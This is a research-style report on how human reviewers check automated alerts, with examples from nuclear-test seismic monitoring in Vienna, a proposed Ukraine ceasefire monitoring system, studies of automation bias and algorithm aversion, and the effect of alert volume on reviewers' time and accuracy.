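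The analysts can question, correct and reject alerts, and they can add events of their own. The events they keep form the Late Event Bulletin (LEB). To be included, an event must be detected by three seismic stations, two infrasound stations, two hydroacoustic (underwater sound) stations or a combination of these. The published Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) is stricter and requires at least three primary stations and a total weight above 4.6. Each arrival time adds 1 to the weight, and measurements of a wave's direction and speed add less.

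The software uses a lower standard by design, because missing an important event would be far worse than raising a false alert. Procopio, Young and Lewis explain in *Using Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2009) that it needed a weight of only 3.55 to declare an event, which two stations could supply. About 85% of the two-station events in the automatic list (SEL3) never reached the reviewed bulletin (REB). The centre relies on its analysts to reject many weak alerts as an ordinary part of their job.

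### How often analysts change the lists

Pearce and Spiliopoulos reported in *Exploiting the skills of waveform data analysts* (2010) that, in the decade to 2010, analysts discarded almost 30% of SEL3 events as invalid and substantially modified another 50%. Three other groups have since counted rejected or added events: Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026); Wang, Bittner and colleagues in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023); and Ali and Alamneh in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* (2025). Their figures and the earlier ones seem inconsistent because the groups compared different lists.

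| Count | Period | Lists compared | Automatic events that did not survive | Share of the reviewed list that analysts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and Spiliopoulos | Decade to 2010 | SEL3 and LEB | Almost 30% | About 20% |
| Procopio and colleagues | 1999–2009 | SEL3 and REB | 53% | 13% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2010–2022 | SEL3 and LEB | Not counted | 27% or about 36% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2013–2023 | SEL1 and LEB | 58% | Not counted |
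| Ali and Alamneh | Published in 2025 | SEL3 and REB | Not counted | About 17%, by scanning |

Much of the variation comes from the REB's stricter rules. Between 2000 and 2024 the LEB contained 1,019,870 events and the REB 815,005, so about a fifth of the events that analysts accepted as real did not qualify for the REB. When a small but genuine earthquake did not qualify, Procopio and colleagues counted it as a software failure, while Pearce and Spiliopoulos did not. Analysts' additions also make up a smaller share of the REB than of the LEB, because most added events are small and small events are the least likely to qualify.

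Wang and colleagues matched the same LEB and SEL3 events in two ways and got different results. Matching by identification number left 167,966 LEB events, or 27%, with no counterpart in SEL3. Matching by time, place and magnitude, using a program called BulCMP, put the figure at about 36%. The results probably differ because an event keeps its number however far an analyst moves it, whereas BulCMP may treat a heavily corrected event as a new one. Both figures are valid, but 27% is closer to the share of events that analysts had to build from scratch.

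The rise from 20% to 27% doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse. Infrasound became part of routine bulletin production only in 2010, and most of the events analysts have added since then are infrasound events.

The newest rejection rate, 58%, is for SEL1, which the software produces with the least data, so it is weak evidence of whether SEL3 has improved since 2010. Totals from Qorbani and colleagues allow a rough estimate for SEL3. Between June 1999 and May 2023, SEL3 contained 1.27 million events and the LEB 945,000. If analysts added 20% to 27% of the LEB themselves, then between 690,000 and 756,000 of its events came from SEL3, and 40% to 46% of SEL3 events did not reach the LEB. This is more than the 30% that analysts discarded as invalid in the first decade, partly because the software sometimes splits one earthquake into two events, and merging them removes one from the list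 without anyone judging it invalid.

Analysts also make many corrections to the events they keep. In *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis*, Alamneh, Qorbani and colleagues examined individual wave arrivals at the main seismic arrays. In 2023 analysts changed the label of about 33% of arrivals and the direction or speed of 29%, and moved the arrival time of 26% by more than two seconds. They could not have made most of these corrections with only an "accept or reject" button.

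### What a silent station reveals

Pearce and Spiliopoulos list nine things that analysts know or can do and that the software did not use effectively. For example, analysts know what a signal from a given region usually looks like when it reaches a given station, and which stations normally record events in that region. They can also recognise a faulty instrument or an unrealistic combination of ground, water and air signals. Most of the nine depend partly on negative evidence, meaning the absence of an expected signal.

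Suppose three distant stations each record a faint wave, and the software combines them into an event in central Australia. Two nearby stations with low noise were also working, and each would detect an event of that size 90% of the time, but neither recorded it. If the event were real and the two stations independent, the chance that both would miss it would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The analyst therefore has a strong reason to reject the event, even though all three recorded waves fit it well. A missing detection at a noisy station on the other side of the world would mean very little, because that station would probably have missed a real event too.

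The standard association software considers only the stations that recorded something. Cohen and colleagues turned the analysts' reasoning into a formula for how well a proposed event fits the whole network:

*L* = (product of *pₛ* × *gₛ* over the stations that recorded it) × (product of 1 − *pₛ* over the stations that did not)

Here *pₛ* is the chance that station *s* would record an event of that size at that place, and *gₛ* measures how well the time and strength of the recorded wave fit that event. The two silent stations in the example would multiply *L* by 0.01. The formula has to leave out any station that was switched off, so an analyst who wants to use negative evidence must know which stations were working.

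Cohen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which SEL1 events analysts would reject, to measure how much it helps to consider the stations that detected nothing. They compared the classifiers at the setting where each wrongly flagged 5% of the events that analysts kept. A classifier that used the recorded waves and basic facts such as magnitude and depth caught 35% of the rejected events. Adding how likely each station had been to record or miss the event raised that to 59%.

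A magnitude 4.4 event near the coast of central Chile shows the opposite error. Eight seismic stations recorded it, but the software mislabeled nearly all of the waves. The event appeared in SEL1 but not in SEL2 or SEL3, and an analyst restored it. Wang and colleagues found that the stations behind the SEL1 version included the three most likely to record an earthquake in that area, which was good evidence that the event was real.

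Wang and colleagues also found that the software regularly made this kind of mistake. At LPAZ, a station in Bolivia, it gave one common label to 130 waves from earthquakes in the area, while analysts gave that label to 1,913. Someone who has worked with the station for a few months could learn to check for this, but a newcomer with the same screen and authority might not.

### Software that helps analysts disagree

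NET-VISA, a program that the centre's analysts have used since 2018, does take into account stations that detected nothing. It proposes possible events and compares how likely it is that each one happened and produced the detected waves with how likely it is that the event did not happen and the waves are noise or came from something else. Developers set many of the program's probabilities from the analysts' past bulletins. After working through SEL3, analysts press a button to see events that only NET-VISA has found, and they accept or reject those too.

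Analysts will soon start from a list produced by NET-VISA, a change that the CTBTO (2026) says in its annual report for 2025 was approved by a working group of member states. This should give them a better first list, but they could lose an independent check. At present, they can use NET-VISA to find what a differently designed program missed. If NET-VISA produces the first list, running it again afterwards will add little, and analysts will have to find its omissions with other tools or by eye. NET-VISA could also miss the same things analysts tend to miss, because their past decisions helped set its probabilities.

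The classifiers that Cohen and colleagues developed would do the opposite job, flagging events that are probably false. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification* (2026) reports that one classifier flagged more than 72% of false SEL1 events and 5% of valid ones in a year of data not used to train it. The threshold could be made stricter to flag fewer valid events, or looser to catch more false ones. In a 2025 poster, *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*, the same group caught 45% of false events while flagging fewer than 1% of valid ones, and 82% while flagging fewer than 10%.

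Even a 5% error rate would be too high for a filter that deleted events automatically. The test year had 61,658 SEL1 events. If about 42% were valid, as in the full dataset, the filter would remove about 26,000 false events but also about 1,300 real ones, or three or four a day. In 2009, Procopio and colleagues rejected this use for their best classifier, which was right 83% of the time, because it might screen out a real event of interest.

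The classifier is more promising as a way to prompt analysts to recheck an event. Many of the valid events that it wrongly flagged as false did have errors in their evidence. In some, the software had failed to connect a wave at a "silent" station with the event, and the score rose once analysts corrected this.

Cohen and colleagues also decided not to let the classifier use an event's location directly. Location would help it predict which events are false, since real earthquakes cluster in known zones. But a state that wanted to hide a nuclear test could then choose a place where the classifier was more likely to dismiss events.

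### Are the analysts right?

These figures show that analysts change the lists a great deal, but not how often the changes are correct. Nearly all of this research uses the LEB as ground truth. An automatic event counts as "false" if the analysts rejected it, so the classifier's 72% measures how well it agrees with them. For the same reason, we can't use the rejection rates to calculate *H*, the chance that a reviewer rejects a false alert, or *F*, the chance that a reviewer rejects a true one.

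A test covering 15 to 17 September 2024 came closer to a blind second review. A separate team or process produced a baseline bulletin several weeks after the original, and *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline* (Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. The original Reviewed Event Bulletin contained 215 of the baseline's 238 events, or 90.3%, against a target of 98%. It also contained 36 events that were not in the baseline. It included 61 of the 63 baseline events of magnitude 4.0 and above. A magnitude 4.0 underground nuclear test in hard rock, with no attempt to hide it, would have a yield of roughly 250 to 400 tonnes of TNT.

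The result is reassuring for larger events but less so for small ones, because two careful reviews of the same three days disagreed on dozens of them. Both bulletins also relied on the same stations, so they could share mistakes. Still, few monitoring bodies have tested their reviewers this way and published where they fell short.

### Why the review works

The most important condition is probably that the analysts control what the centre publishes. An event they reject stays out of the REB, and they don't have to persuade a commander or a minister first. They can also open the original recordings from every station, including those the software did not use. Without those recordings, they could not recognise when the absence of a signal matters or add an event.

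Written criteria let reviewers justify a decision in terms that colleagues can check. Ali and Alamneh describe strict rules on labels, timing, direction and magnitude for every event that analysts add. Analysts rely on experience for what the rules leave out, and they gain it quickly because SEL3 has averaged about 145 events a day since 1999. They see so many false events that rejecting one is routine.

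The analysts also have more time than most alert reviewers, though it is still limited. The centre aims to publish the REB within ten days, a target that will drop to two days when the treaty enters into force. Qorbani and colleagues report that at least 20% of the workload already exceeds the analysis unit's capacity, and the unit often needs two outside helpers.

The political conditions are also unusually favourable. No government gains anything when an analyst moves an earthquake's estimated location by 50 km. Member states, not the analysts, use the centre's findings to decide whether an event was a nuclear test and who carried it out. Some states also do their own review. Belgium's national data centre examined 325 measurements of radioactive particles that the Vienna centre had flagged in 2024 and judged most of the detections irrelevant to the treaty, according to *Technical and scientific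 activities of the Belgian Data Centre*. A suspected nuclear test would put much more pressure on the analysts, and their daily work on earthquakes cannot show how they would handle it.

### Could the method work for a ceasefire in Ukraine?

*Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Dando, Egeland and Schutte, 2025), a European Leadership Network policy brief, proposes using these methods to monitor a ceasefire in Ukraine. In a working example, the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR automatically detected and located 1,282 explosions in an area of about 300 by 220 km in northern Ukraine between 24 February and 3 November 2022. Its data came from the Malyn array north-west of Kyiv, a group of 24 seismometers that belongs to the nuclear-test monitoring network.

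As in the Vienna review, NORSAR's team set a low detection threshold to miss fewer explosions, and people then screened the results for false alerts. The screeners had the original recordings and specialist training. But Dando and colleagues don't report how many alerts the screeners rejected, so we can't tell how much the screening improved the list.

A missing signal would be much weaker evidence against an alert with this equipment. The Malyn seismometers are only about 2 km apart on average, so they record a distant explosion under similar conditions and miss it for similar reasons. The team found infrasound traces in only about 30% of cases, so most of the explosions it accepted had none, and their absence is a poor reason to reject an alert. Dando and colleagues want new sensors in the south and east, where coverage is thin, to detect more explosions. A denser network would also give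 reviewers better reasons to reject false alerts.

Existing sensors also generally cannot detect explosions as small as those from light mortars or hand grenades, even in the better-covered north-west. The Vienna rule of three primary stations would exclude many real attacks, so a mission would need its own criteria, preferably ones both sides had accepted before the first disputed explosion.

Reviewers would also have to separate attacks from quarry blasts, which are real explosions with an innocent cause. Dismissing alerts near known quarries would create the loophole that Cohen and colleagues wanted to avoid, since a gun crew could set up beside a quarry. It would be safer for quarry operators to announce their blasts in advance and for reviewers to compare each alert with the announced time and size.

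Finding out whether the reviewers were right would be harder than in Vienna. NORSAR's list was highly consistent with a public map of attacks compiled from media reports, but NORSAR also detected many attacks that the media had not reported. An alert with no matching report could therefore be a false alert or an unreported attack. Dando and colleagues hope that the sensors will spare monitors much of the slow and risky work of examining craters. But patrols would still need to visit a random sample of sites, where the ground is safe enough, to check the software and the reviewers.

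The brief also gives the system two jobs that need different speeds. One is early warning, to protect civilians and let senior officials contain local fighting. The other is a public record that helps verify claims and deter violations. SEL1 shows the risk of combining them, because it is available within an hour but analysts later reject more than half of it. A mission could quickly send warnings, clearly marked as unreviewed, to people who may need to take shelter, and keep explosions off the public map until a reviewer has checked them. NORSAR already does something like the first job around Ukraine's nuclear power plants. NORSAR's *Objective War Zone Monitoring with Seismic Data* describes how it set up automatic surveillance there and reports explosions near reactors to Norway's radiation protection authority.

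Dando and colleagues expect both sides to keep the sensors running, because the stations on a country's own territory are the ones most likely to record attacks against it. This is a good argument for a country that expects to be shelled, but a weaker one for a country that plans to stage or exaggerate an attack on itself, because a working sensor nearby could expose the lie. Reviewers would need to see at once when a station had gone offline, and treat the gap in its data as missing data.

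The largest difference from Vienna is that almost every explosion could lead to an accusation. Dando and colleagues acknowledge that seismology alone cannot establish who was responsible, and that one side could stage an attack to blame the other.

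## Do people defer to automated alerts or distrust them?

The analysts in Vienna reject or correct most of their software's results. You would expect the opposite from much of the research on people and machines, which describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Other researchers have found algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it more reliable than the alternative.

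Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output, like a reviewer who accepts an alert for shelling when the sound was thunder. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, like a camera operator who dismisses a flash on the screen because no alert came with it.

Deference and distrust both concern how readily a reviewer rejects alerts, which the measure *c* describes. A more distrustful reviewer rejects more false alerts, but also more true ones. Many of the experiments do not measure *d′*, which separately describes how well a reviewer can tell true alerts from false ones.

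### Deference in the cockpit

The idea of automation bias comes largely from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments did much better.

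A related NASA report, *Automation*, compared performance on the same events with and without a computer aid. The aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error. The comparison also showed that having the aid caused the omission errors, which general complacency could not explain.

Whether such an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose monitors working alone notice 90% of explosions. With software, they notice 93% of the explosions it flags but only 60% of those it misses. That is a gain of 3 percentage points on flagged explosions and a loss of 30 on the others, so monitors would notice fewer explosions overall if the software missed more than about one in eleven. A mission could replace these hypothetical figures with its own measurements.

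Adding a second person does not necessarily help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events the automation did not flag and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. A blind second review would avoid part of this problem.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic displays. Some received instructions meant to make them feel accountable for their performance, but the instructions had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of the instructions, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and it may simply mean that careful pilots feel more accountable.

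Pilots in the same study also sometimes "remembered" cues that they had expected but that were not there. A reviewer could make the same mistake and sincerely report that the camera footage confirmed an alert when it had not. A log of which files the reviewer opened would be better evidence than the reviewer's memory.

### Deference in a military identification task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to monitoring. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively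 tested or still in testing.

Participants with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch answers after AI advice. They had a 25% chance of switching, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

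But switching can be reasonable. The advice was right in about half the rounds, chosen at random, and the average participant got only 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as having "extensive testing". The results for participants who had done poorly in practice are more useful for judging whether people could tell good advice from bad. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches after AI advice corrected an error, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70% of the switches were corrections.

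In May 2025 researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, which would partly explain why they are low. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed its advice 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

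Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, when AI had become far more familiar. They were much better at the task too, getting 77% of practice answers right against the public's 52%, and adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove that advantage.

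The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change. The paper analyses 1,592 rounds, which is close to the 1,560 in which you would expect the AI to give any advice (702 people, five easier rounds each, and a 4 in 9 chance of AI advice). This suggests that the paper did not exclude rounds where the first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues themselves caution that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

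The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The difference would be sensible if the description were informative, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often. A monitoring mission that tells reviewers its software has passed rigorous tests could likewise make them accept more alerts, both true and false.

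### Distrust in targeting decisions

Shooting at someone is a much weightier decision than identifying an aircraft on a screen. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, criticizes legal and ethical scholars for often assuming, without evidence, that people will approve an AI system's targets without scrutiny. These scholars also tend to overlook research suggesting that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

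Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested the assumption. Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends what to do. The gap was larger when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a planned survey experiment in which military personnel would assess simulated targets.

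*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, appears to be the full report of this work. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system, including its interface. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the effect, so the preference for human sources could be slight or strong.

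This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers always defer to AI, but weaker evidence that they review it well, because an officer can trust software less than a colleague and still trust it too much. The reported result also concerns how many strikes participants approved. It does not show whether they refused those based on wrong information, so we can't calculate *H* or *F* from it.

People may also behave differently in a real war. Early media reports on Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify suspected militants in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably incorrect, and say that use of the system reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, an operator who approved a target may have been following the rules of engagement rather than showing automation bias. Similarly,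 if a ceasefire mission required staff to report every alert with a score above 0.9, its records would show reviewers agreeing with the software almost every time. Training them to be more sceptical would achieve little until the mission changed the rule.

Some people neither defer nor object to automated input. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes a 2024 study of software that detects and labels things on a screen. Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenarios. The Australian Army Research Centre, apparently describing the same experiments, reports that AI input made no detectable difference to decisions. Participants seemed confident in what they could see for themselves.

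Ignoring a machine can also be disastrous. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement.

### Call workers who caught a computer's mistakes

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study whether people doing their real jobs can recognise when a machine is wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as a family's past contact with child welfare and the courts. The highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" flag, and workers could decline to investigate them only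 with a supervisor's approval.

Because of the fault, the tool sometimes read information in the records as zero and showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores. Workers had sent 66% of all flagged calls for investigation, but only 57% of those that should not have been flagged. They were somewhat more likely to overrule the tool when it was wrong, even though overruling it took extra effort.

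Workers were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have had good reason, because social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This check covers only the calls that workers chose to investigate, so it leaves out children whose risk both the tool and the workers missed.

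The figures for flagged calls allow a rough estimate of discernment. Workers overruled 43% of wrong flags, so *H* is 0.43. They overruled 34% of all flags, so *F*, the rate for correct flags, must be below 0.34. It was probably about 0.29, because workers did not investigate 29% of the calls that truly belonged in the highest-risk group. These values give a *d′* of about 0.4, much closer to that of the hypothetical reviewer who picked alerts at random than to the good reviewer's 3.2. But this estimate may understate the workers' discernment, because they could decline to investigate for reasons unrelated to the score, such as a recent visit to the same family.

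De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers caught errors. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, which showed the correct information even when the tool had misread it. They also had time to check those records and had learned the job before the tool existed. A ceasefire reviewer who sees only the clip that triggered an alert has none of these advantages. If wind noise in the clip sounds like an explosion, the reviewer may make the same mistake as the software.

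### Can people do what oversight rules ask of them?

The Allegheny result is encouraging, but the workers' experience may not last. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee automation gradually lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes, because they practise less when software does most of the work. They add that people who must approve one request after another may develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely. They also point out that official frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether anyone realistically can do it.

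If they are right, requiring a person to review every alert could do harm. A mission might accept weaker software because it expects a reviewer to catch the errors, and governments might trust the mission's reports more than they should.

The two groups that seem to contradict this argument, the Allegheny workers and the analysts in Vienna, had both kept their skills. The workers had done the job without a score, and the analysts get constant practice because so many automatic events are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues mainly discuss AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement, and much of their evidence comes from people using AI to write text or code. That evidence may not fully apply to someone who checks recordings of explosions. But De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar worry about workers who join after a tool is in place. A monitoring mission could test this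 by comparing how many planted errors its newcomers and veterans catch.

Even a reviewer with some discernment can make good software worse. Let *P* be the software's precision. If the mission accepts every alert, it handles a share *P* of them correctly. With a reviewer, that share becomes *P*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *P*)*H*. Review therefore increases the number of correct decisions only when

*H*/*F* > *P*/(1 − *P*).

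On the quiet night in the earlier example, precision was 16%, so a reviewer would improve the record by rejecting false alerts at more than 0.19 times the rate of true ones. Even a reviewer who rejected alerts at random would meet that threshold, since most of the alerts were false. During heavy fighting, precision was 68%, so a reviewer would have to reject false alerts at more than 2.1 times the rate of true ones. At 95% precision, the ratio would have to exceed 19.

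The Allegheny rates of 0.43 and 0.29 give a ratio of about 1.5. A reviewer with those rates would raise the share of alerts handled correctly from 16% to about 48% on the quiet night, but lower it from 68% to about 62% during heavy fighting. This may help explain a common result in research on risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people given a machine's predictions may improve but still do worse than the predictions alone.

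The formula treats reporting a false attack and leaving out a real one as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the false report does five times as much harm, the required ratio is five times lower, or 3.8 instead of 19 for the most precise software. For a team that sends warnings to civilians, missing a real attack may be the worse mistake, and the required ratio would rise.

Overrides can also introduce bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in which judges overrode low- and moderate-risk recommendations more often for black defendants than for white ones. In a ceasefire mission, reviewers might similarly override alerts in ways that disadvantage the side they dislike.

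### What this means for monitoring

None of these studies tested ceasefire monitors, and they differ in ways that could account for much of their disagreement.

| Study | Who took part | Other evidence they had | How accurate the machine was | What a mistake could cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Students | Flight instruments | Very reliable, not perfect | Nothing outside the simulator | Did worse with the aid than others did without it |
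| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | A partly hidden aircraft | Right half the time | Nothing real | 16% to 25% switched after AI advice, depending on their overall AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | Army cadets | The same | Right half the time | Nothing real | About 8% followed wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Little in some versions, more in others | Not reported | Civilian deaths, in an imagined strike | Less willing to act on AI than on human intelligence |
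| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline staff | The call and the original records | Usually close to the intended score | Harm to a real child or family | Overruled wrong flags more often than right ones |

Access to independent evidence is probably the most important difference between these cases. The Allegheny workers could check the score against records that the fault had not affected, and participants in the Australian experiments relied on what they saw. Having evidence does not guarantee that people will use it to check an alert, since the students with the flight computer had instruments too. But without it, a reviewer who doubts an alert can only guess whether it is right, based on whether they trust the machine in general.

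The machine's accuracy also affects how attentive people are. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on an algorithm less after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. The same reviewers could therefore shift between over-trusting and distrusting alerts during a conflict. In heavy fighting, when most alerts are correct, they may stop checking. When the front is quiet and five out of six alerts are false, they may start dismissing alerts out of habit, including the one that reports a real attack.

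De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that studies of automation bias have mostly used tasks with answers that can in principle be checked, such as diagnosing a fault, while studies of algorithm aversion have mostly used predictions of the future. This pattern suggests that deference is the greater danger with detection alerts and distrust is the greater danger with forecast alerts, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

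Whether people defer to alerts or distrust them may depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake. For an officer considering a strike, refusing is the cautious choice. For a hotline worker, caution usually means investigating, which fits the finding that the Allegheny staff were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. In a study of faulty sentencing recommendations in Maryland, which De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite, judges were more likely to accept errors that made a sentence for a violent offence too short than errors that made it too long. In a ceasefire mission, the cautious choice is less obvious, because a false report can lead to retaliation and a missing one can hide an attack. Reviewers whose false report has already caused a diplomatic complaint will probably reject more alerts, whether or not the evidence has changed.

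A mission could find out which tendency its staff have by adapting the flight-simulator experiment. One group of reviewers would search a past night's recordings without alerts. Another would search the same recordings with alerts, some of them deliberately false, and with some real explosions left unflagged. If the second group reported more explosions that never happened, the false alerts would be causing commission errors. If it found fewer of the unflagged explosions, the reviewers would be relying on the alerts to decide where to look. If it rejected correct alerts for explosions that the first group had found, distrust would be causing the mission to miss real explosions.

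## How much time does a review need, and what happens without it?

The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught wrong scores partly because they had time to open the original records. In a ceasefire mission, the people who set the alert threshold and hire the analysts largely decide how much time reviewers have, often long before the first alert.

### A day's work on a ceasefire line

On a hypothetical front, sensors record 10,000 signals a day, 100 of them from real violations. The detector catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 signals. That makes 585 alerts, of which about 15% are correct. Three analysts working six hours each have 1,080 minutes in total, or less than two minutes per alert.

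Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes, long enough to play the recording, look through the nearest camera's footage and read the patrol's notes. The analysts can then check 108 alerts a day and must leave the other 477 unchecked. The table shows what changes if the mission raises the detector's threshold so that it catches 80 violations and wrongly flags only 1% of the other signals.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
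|---|---|---|
| Real violations missed by the detector | 10 | 20 |
| False alerts | 495 | 99 |
| All alerts | 585 | 179 |
| Precision | 15% | 45% |
| Time per alert with three analysts | 1 min 51 s | 6 min 2 s |
| Analysts needed to give every alert ten minutes | 17 | 5 |
| Real violations among 108 alerts picked at random | About 17 | About 48 |

The higher threshold misses ten more real violations, which no reviewer will ever see, but the same three analysts now get to almost three times as many of the real ones. Reviewing the alerts at the lower threshold would take 17 people, so an official who chose it to avoid missing attacks could not rely on three analysts to weed out the extra false alerts.

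The mission could keep the lower threshold and have analysts start with the highest-scoring alerts. They would find at least as many real violations as with the higher threshold, because the 179 alerts that pass it are the top of the longer list. The low-scoring alerts would go unread, so the number of analysts would act as a second threshold. If small mortars tend to score low, the mission would rarely confirm mortar fire, even though nobody had decided to ignore it.

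A quick first look does not solve the problem either. Suppose analysts spend one minute on every alert and ten more on each one they can't dismiss. At the lower threshold, the first look takes 585 minutes. Even if it removed every false alert and kept all 90 real ones, checking those would take another 900 minutes, and the total would be far more time than the analysts have. At the higher threshold, a perfect first look and the full checks would take 979 minutes, which leaves time to check about ten false alerts if the first look misses some.

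These averages are also based on alerts arriving evenly, but shelling comes in bursts. If half of the 179 alerts came during a two-hour exchange of fire at night, a single analyst on duty would have about 80 seconds for each. A mission should therefore staff for its worst hours as well as its average day.

### What a flood of false alerts does to reviewers

Computer security teams have dealt with this kind of overload for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, defines alert fatigue as a state in which any of three measures exceeds what the site can tolerate: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the share of harmless events that people or software wrongly treat as attacks, or the loss of accuracy over a shift. In the ceasefire example, ten-minute checks would leave 82% of alerts without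 a decision at the lower threshold and 40% at the higher one.

Real security centres report similar figures. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and said that 83% were false. As a vendor, Vectra AI has an interest in making the problem look large, but hospitals have the same problem. Between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid, and staff respond more slowly to real emergencies as a result.

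The base rate can be much lower than in the ceasefire example. The survey of alert screening cites measurements from one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Analysts who picked 108 of those alerts at random each day would find a real one about every three months. Security analysts learn to ignore a whole class of alerts when harmless local activity explains them, which can be sensible until an attacker learns which alerts they ignore.

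Researchers had long argued that false alarms make analysts perform worse, but had rarely tested this in computer security. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested it with 51 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. They played junior security analysts and judged 50 alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, within an implausibly short time. Some alarms had an innocent explanation, such as a private network that disguised the user's location. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. These rates are close to the 55% and 85% that the two thresholds produce in the ceasefire example.

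The median precision of the alarms that people passed on for investigation was 33% in the group with more false alarms and 80% in the other group. The paper reports this as "47% lower", meaning 47 percentage points. The median participant in the group with more false alarms also took 40% longer to finish. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alarms they caught.

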